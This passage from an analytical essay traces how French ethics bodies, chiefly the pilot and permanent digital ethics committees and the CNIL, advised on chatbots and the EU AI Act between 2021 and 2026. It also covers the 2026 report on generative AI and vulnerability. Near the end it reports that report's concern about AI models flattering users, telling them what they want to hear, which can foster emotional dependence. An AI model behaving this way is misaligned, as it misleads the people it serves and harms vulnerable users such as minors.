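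Barrot's own government took nearly the opposite position. President Emmanuel Macron had announced 500 million euros for AI in June 2023 to keep France competitive. On 15 November, Constance Le Grip, a member of parliament from Macron's party, told the National Assembly's European affairs committee that rules for foundation models should be based on proven risks. She argued that excessive constraints so early in the value chain could prevent a European industry from emerging. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, replied that this reversed the priorities and that an ethical framework protecting rights should come first. The exchange appears in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Grip, 2023).

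Days later, journalists obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would come without sanctions at first. Despite the word "mandatory", they would bind only companies that signed them, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that the change could endanger the whole Act.

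According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the paper argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology, and that the Act should regulate accordingly. This is a serious argument, and it fits the committee's own example of the poem. But regulating applications does not protect against a flaw that only the model's maker can find or repair, and under the proposal a company that refused to sign would have had no duties for its model.

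The final EU Act sets separate, binding duties for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, instead of adopting the G7 approach or self-regulation. All providers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also supply technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by adversarial methods, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can still use codes voluntarily to show that they comply.

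### Agreement and influence

The Act resembles the two opinions in several places, but little of this is the committee's doing. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 already required chatbots to identify themselves and banned certain manipulative systems. The committee knew this draft when it took the same position on both points. Its demand that users consent to any intended influence went further than the Act, which bans only harmful practices and does not restrict ordinary nudges. The Act also does not directly limit how human a chatbot may seem, which was the subject of the committee's first recommendation.

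It is more plausible that the opinion influenced the rules on marking AI output. The 2021 draft required people to disclose deepfakes, and negotiators later added a duty for providers to mark everything their systems generate. This timing is consistent with French influence but does not prove it, and the idea was not specifically French. Anthropic traces its watermark to a proposal that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022.

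The law also gives readers less than C6 would have. A machine-readable mark is useful only to someone with a detector. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, AI-generated text generally needs a visible notice only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and no notice is needed if a person has properly reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for it. The code of practice that explains how to mark output is voluntary, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* notes, but marking itself is mandatory. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

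*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* changed some of the dates in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and it gave providers of existing generative systems four more months to start marking the systems' output. The table includes these changes.

| Subject | The committee's request | Final AI Act rule | Date of application |
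|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to a machine (2021, Recommendation 2) | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Manipulation | Disclose intended influence and obtain consent; try to rule out malicious manipulation (2021, Recommendations 5 and 6) | Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, and on exploiting age, disability or hardship, where they distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
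| Marking of output | Make watermarks compulsory (2023, C6 and G4) | Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026; postponed to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk status | Include all marketed foundation models and generative systems (2023, G7) | Not adopted: the status depends on the use or on the product that contains the AI | Listed uses: 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. Regulated products: 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
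| Model testing | Test every foundation model before release and publish the results (2023, C8) | Evaluation and adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk; no general duty to publish the results | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

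## From pilot to permanent committee, and its place beside the CNIL, 2021 to 2026

Recommendations on the pilot committee's future were due in 2021, but the government did not create a permanent committee until May 2024. The pilot lasted almost four and a half years and wrote both of its opinions on chatbots as a temporary body.

### Three possible homes

The pilot's members argued for a successor. Germain and colleagues ended their 2022 book with a manifesto that called a permanent committee urgent and its independence essential. In the preface, Jean-François Delfraissy, president of the CCNE, wrote that two years of work had fully confirmed the value of such a committee. They were arguing for their own work to continue, and they left open where the new body should sit.

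One option was to keep digital ethics inside the CCNE, which had staff, a tested procedure and a reputation built over forty years. Many questions, such as AI in diagnosis, belong to both bioethics and digital ethics. The bioethics law of 2021 had widened the CCNE's remit to the health effects of advances in any field, so it could already have studied how chatbots affect people's mental health. But a committee for the life sciences would probably have treated copyright or disinformation as side issues.

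A separate committee, which Cédric Villani had wanted in 2018, could give these subjects its full attention. Max Dauchet, the former chair of CERNA, argued in the same book that public debate on digital technology needed a coordinator as visible and legitimate as the CCNE is for the life sciences. The drawbacks were the cost of yet another public body and the need to build its reputation from nothing.

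The government could also have relied on the CNIL, the data protection authority, which a 2016 law had already made responsible for leading reflection on the ethics of digital technologies. The CNIL has hundreds of staff and can see through inspections what companies do with data, while an advisory committee has to learn this from hearings. But companies may speak less freely to an authority that can fine them. Gwendal Le Grand, who worked at the CNIL and sat on the pilot, described in the book how people first approached the social questions of digital technology through law, then complemented this with ethical reflection. This is a good argument for having both legal and ethical reflection, but it doesn't settle whether they need separate institutions.

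Another choice was whether to create the permanent committee by law or by decree. A decree needs only the executive's signature, without the parliamentary vote that a law requires. But a later prime minister can repeal a decree just as easily, whereas a later government would need parliament to undo a law.

### The decree of May 2024

The government chose to create a separate committee, by Decree 2024-463 of 23 May 2024, and left its administration with the CCNE. Under the decree, the committee's task is to contribute to reflection on the ethical issues of digital science, technology and their uses. According to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), it does this through opinions, reference documents, public debates and work with similar bodies abroad. The President of the Republic, members of the government, universities and foundations of recognised public interest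 can refer questions to it, and it can also take up subjects itself.

The committee has a president and twenty members, with equal numbers of women and men. They serve three-year terms, renewable once:

- The Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, France's highest administrative and ordinary courts, each appoint one member.
- Ministers propose seven members.
- The CCNE, the CNIL and the government's advisory council on digital policy each propose one.
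- Academies, research organisations and associations of universities and graduate schools propose six researchers.
- The state's economic and social council and the Defender of Rights (the public ombudsman) each propose one member from civil society.

The decree attaches the committee to the Prime Minister, but the CCNE still runs its administration and finances, according to Debaets, Palma-Amalric and colleagues in their annual review, *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l’année 2024*. If a subject concerns both committees, their presidents can jointly convene them as a single college. The pilot committee and the CCNE had voted separately on their joint opinions. The CCNE welcomed the new committee in a press release of 27 May 2024 and promised to keep writing opinions with it.

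The two committees still have very different legal footings. The CCNE was established by articles of the public health code that only parliament can change. The code's implementing rules, compiled in AP-HP's *Comité consultatif national d'éthique pour les sciences de la vie*, even cover what happens if a member is absent for too long. The Prime Minister named CCNE members under the code in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 14 mai 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025). For the digital committee's appointments, he could cite only the decree of 2024, as the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025) shows.

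Parliament also has a say in who leads the CCNE. Before Delfraissy's renewal in 2021, the social affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale heard him and gave its opinion under Article 13 of the Constitution. That article lets parliamentary committees block a presidential appointment if three-fifths of the votes cast go against it. The president of the digital committee does not appear to need such a hearing.

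The decree attaches the committee to the government, which the committee may have to criticise. In 2023 the pilot committee wanted stricter rules for foundation models than the government did. A government that disliked such advice could let the committee lapse when its five-year term ends, probably in May 2029, without having to abolish it.

### Fifteen months without members

At the end of 2024 the committee still had neither a president nor members, although CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024* predicted that both would be in place at the start of 2025. President Emmanuel Macron named Claude Kirchner president of the committee by decree on 25 February 2025. Prime Minister François Bayrou appointed the members on 4 September, more than fifteen months after the decree that created the committee, or about a quarter of its five-year life.

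The government does not seem to have explained the delay. Macron called early elections less than three weeks after the decree, and France changed prime minister twice before Bayrou signed the appointments. This political turmoil probably explains part of the delay, but Macron could have appointed the committee's president without waiting for a new parliament.

As a result, the committee had nobody to represent it at the AI summit that Macron hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Former members of the pilot had partly stood in for it. In November 2024 the CCNE held a conference on digital ethics in Paris that carried the summit's label and was officially in partnership with the new committee. But former members could not adopt an opinion, and France had no official digital ethics committee able to comment on the summit's conclusions.

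Kirchner had directed the pilot and chaired CERNA before that. Six of the twenty members had also sat on the pilot, going by the list in CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). They include Raja Chatila and Alexei Grinbaum, two of the three rapporteurs of the opinion on generative AI, but not the third, Laurence Devillers. The newcomers include Francis Bach, a machine-learning researcher at Inria, and Fabien Tarissan, a computer scientist who sits on the CNIL. Members are unpaid and independent of the institutions that proposed them. The new appointments added expertise in law and AI, but the committee still has no member from a company that builds large language models.

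CCNEN's announcement of Kirchner's appointment, *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), is surprisingly commercial. It calls ethics a "strategic lever" and promises to show that ethics and competitiveness reinforce each other. This is sometimes true, but an ethics committee is most useful when it isn't. Éric Germain, now a member, had warned in the 2022 book against "marketing" ethics designed to reassure people.

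### What the permanent committee has published

The CCNE's activity report listed three priorities for the new committee, the CCNEN: young people, democracy in a digital society, and the environment. The CCNEN's first substantial text was *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques*, a joint declaration with the CCNE on young people and social media, published on 23 February 2026.

The declaration criticises recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement, as well as generative AI and "AI companions" that do the same. In 2021 the pilot had not recommended any limit on training for engagement. The two committees suggested that governments require protective default settings for the youngest users and give everyone simple controls over recommendations. They placed responsibility for this on designers alone, not on users or parents.

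This goes further than the 2021 opinion, but the declaration's evidence is about social media. The declaration cites a report by the health agency ANSES on adolescents, a study by the media regulator Arcom on minors online and the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok. The comparison with AI companions is plausible, since a companion can also keep people engaged by adapting to them. But the comparison takes up only a few lines, and the committees do not say how a designer should limit engagement in a conversation, which has no feed to reorder.

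The committee issued its first opinion on 7 April 2026, more than two years after the pilot's last one. The opinion, written jointly with the CCNE, covers brain-computer interfaces and other devices that measure or alter nervous system activity. It is Opinion 150 for the CCNE and Opinion 10 for the digital committee, which continued the pilot's numbering. In *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), the CCNE and CCNEN call for a ban on invasive devices outside medicine, explicit consent for the use of neural data, and protection against discrimination based on such data, especially at work. They consider the benefits outside medicine uncertain.

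The CCNE had already run a working group on brain-computer interfaces in 2023 and 2024, so the opinion shows that the two committees can work together, but not how quickly the new one can work alone. The opinion also had a better route into law than those on chatbots. The committees asked to include the subject in the national debates before the next bioethics law. The CCNE held these debates in 2026, with 330 events and about 20,000 participants. It then published its own advice for the future law, announced in CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*. Digital ethics has no equivalent cycle, except where it overlaps with health.

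As of early December 2026, the permanent committee does not appear to have published an opinion on chatbots. In January 2026, however, Kirchner chaired a session at a conference on AI companions (conference programme, Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, 2026). Officials from the CNIL, Arcom and the telecoms regulator Arcep then discussed what regulators could do.

### How the CNIL practises ethics

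The CNIL carries out its ethics mission mainly through a series of public debates called "air", short for futures, innovations and revolutions in French. CNIL's *Évènement air 2026* (2026) announced that the latest, on persuasion, manipulation and foreign interference in elections, would take place on 16 November 2026. The CNIL had a practical reason to choose this subject, because it also handles complaints about political messages. According to Debaets and colleagues, its election observatory received 61.5% more reports during the 2024 snap elections than during the 2022 elections, and 59% of the 2024 reports concerned text messages.

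In 2020, before the pilot committee's opinion, the CNIL published *À votre écoute*, a white paper on the ethical, technical and legal questions raised by voice assistants. The white paper and the 2021 opinion cover overlapping technology but start with different problems. The white paper examined what a device records, who can use the recordings and how data protection law applies, and gave users practical advice, such as switching off the microphone. The pilot committee was more interested in what happens when a machine speaks, even if it stores nothing. For example, a deadbot could comply with data protection law and still harm the person who talks to it.

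This difference has since narrowed. The CNIL and Groupe VYV, a French mutual insurance group, surveyed young people about conversational AI. Many of them now confide in it about personal or even intimate subjects. Such confidences are sensitive data, but the survey also touches on attachment and dependence, the central concern of the 2021 opinion.

A law of 21 May 2024, two days before the decree on the ethics committee, also gave the CNIL new powers over online advertising and over organisations that collect data donated for the public good. Debaets and colleagues write that the CNIL "never stops absorbing" problems related to personal data, and report that some legal scholars see it as gradually replacing judges in this field.

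The table adds the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the government's advisory council on AI and digital policy.

| | Permanent ethics committee | CNIL | Conseil de l'IA et du numérique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Decree of 2024, for five years | Created in 1978; ethics mission under a law of 2016 | Installed in 2025; replaced a council set up in 2011 |
| Mandate | Reflection on digital ethics | Data protection, plus reflection on digital ethics | Advice to the government on AI and digital policy |
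| Powers | Non-binding opinions | Inspections, orders and fines | Non-binding opinions |
| Method | Referrals or own initiative, working groups, full assembly | Complaints and inspections; public debates and studies on ethics | Consultations and expert commissions |
| Work on chatbots | Pilot's opinions of 2021 and 2023; passage in the 2026 declaration | White paper of 2020; survey of young people | Report of November 2026 |

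### Who enforces the AI Act

The ethics committee does not enforce the AI Act. The European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so it largely oversees the models behind the main chatbots. National authorities check compliance with most of the Act's other requirements.

France debated whether to create a new authority for AI. The CSNP, a commission on digital and postal affairs chaired by the member of parliament Mireille Clapot, recommended an independent authority for AI in its *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* (2024). The alternative was to have an existing independent authority coordinate the others. The commission reported that the main supporters of a new authority feared the CNIL would have too large a role.

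The government preferred to use existing bodies. Under a plan it presented in September 2025, the economy ministry's consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) coordinates enforcement, while the CNIL, Arcom and other authorities supervise the areas closest to their work. The plan needed parliament's approval, and it remains the best guide to how France intends to divide the work. It avoids the cost of a new authority and leaves supervision to bodies that already have the expertise. But the maker of a chatbot for teenagers might have to deal with several authorities, because the product could raise questions of consumer law, data protection and media regulation.

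The think tank Renaissance Numérique had warned about this in *Numérique : l'urgence d'une interrégulation efficace* (2025). It observed that every national regulator was trying to extend its role in digital matters, and that independent authorities increasingly had to work alongside ordinary government departments. Regulators have begun to respond with cooperation agreements, such as the one the CNIL, Arcom and the DGCCRF signed in June 2024 to apply the EU's rules for online platforms.

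### The 2026 report on generative AI and vulnerability

Three years after the government referred generative AI to the pilot committee, a later minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, referred a similar question to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique. On 20 February 2026, she asked the council to set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerability, with particular attention to minors. The council advises the government, helps to shape French positions in Europe and issues its own recommendations, according to a consultation summary by the DITP, the state's public-service reform directorate.

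By then, the permanent ethics committee's members had been in place for more than five months. The committee did not run the inquiry, but two of its members, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski, took part in a personal capacity. Villata co-chaired the inquiry with two psychiatrists, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard. There was a reasonable case for a special commission, since the ethics committee has no psychiatrist and the questions were partly clinical. But the minister could have asked the committee to add outside experts to a working group, as the pilot often did.

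The commission worked on a larger scale than the pilot had in 2023, holding 55 hearings over almost nine months, about twice as long as the pilot took. It handed its report to Macron on 10 November 2026, according to the bioethics news site Gènéthique (*Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »*, 2026).

On chatbots, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* takes up the pilot committee's concern about projection and adds one about flattery, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The commission considers that excessive human-like behaviour and flattery, especially in AI companions, could make users emotionally dependent. It reports that 92% of adolescents say they spend more time with generative AI than they would like. It also warns of "cognitive debt", which builds up as people leave more of their thinking to AI, and cites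 MIT researchers who found a 55% reduction in cognitive activity when people write with a chatbot. The commission also found that 16% of French people had used generative AI to refine their choice in the latest municipal elections.

Its 18 recommendations start from the principle that the burden of protecting users should not fall on them or those around them. The two ethics committees had taken the same position on young people in February. This principle is stronger than the pilot's 2021 advice, which relied heavily on informing users and obtaining their consent. The commission insisted that France should also seize the benefits of generative AI, and did not conclude that people should avoid it.

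### Too many committees?

Other public bodies worked on related subjects in the same year. The competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into chatbots in January and heard from Google, OpenAI and the CNIL before publishing its *Avis relatif au fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In June the national human rights commission (CNCDH) unanimously adopted its *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026), on the design of digital services. The state's auditor, the Cour des comptes, had recommended in December 2023 that the commission work on rights in technology, according to Debaets and colleagues.

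Critics can fairly ask why France needs so many bodies in this field. They often have to recruit the same experts, and companies must answer similar questions several times. A minister can also pick the body whose advice is likely to be most convenient. Small budgets make these problems worse, because the ethics committees can pay for little research of their own.

The committee's overlap with the CNIL is the easiest to defend. If the CNIL alone decided which chatbots were ethically acceptable, companies might treat its moral advice as a warning of future fines. A separate committee can say that a lawful product is wrong, or that a law is badly designed, without having to apply the law itself. It can also study harms that have little to do with personal data. The CNIL's seat on the committee lets the two bodies exchange information but still make their decisions separately.

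That defence does not work for the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, because neither it nor the ethics committee enforces anything. The council can claim a broader role in economic and European policy, but a report on emotional dependence and the protection of minors is close to what the pilot produced in 2021 and 2023. The council does propose one member of the ethics committee, currently Villata. A clearer division would leave policy to the council and send questions such as AI companions to the ethics committee, with a budget for outside experts. The government could do this without a new law, since ministers already have the right to refer questions to the committee.
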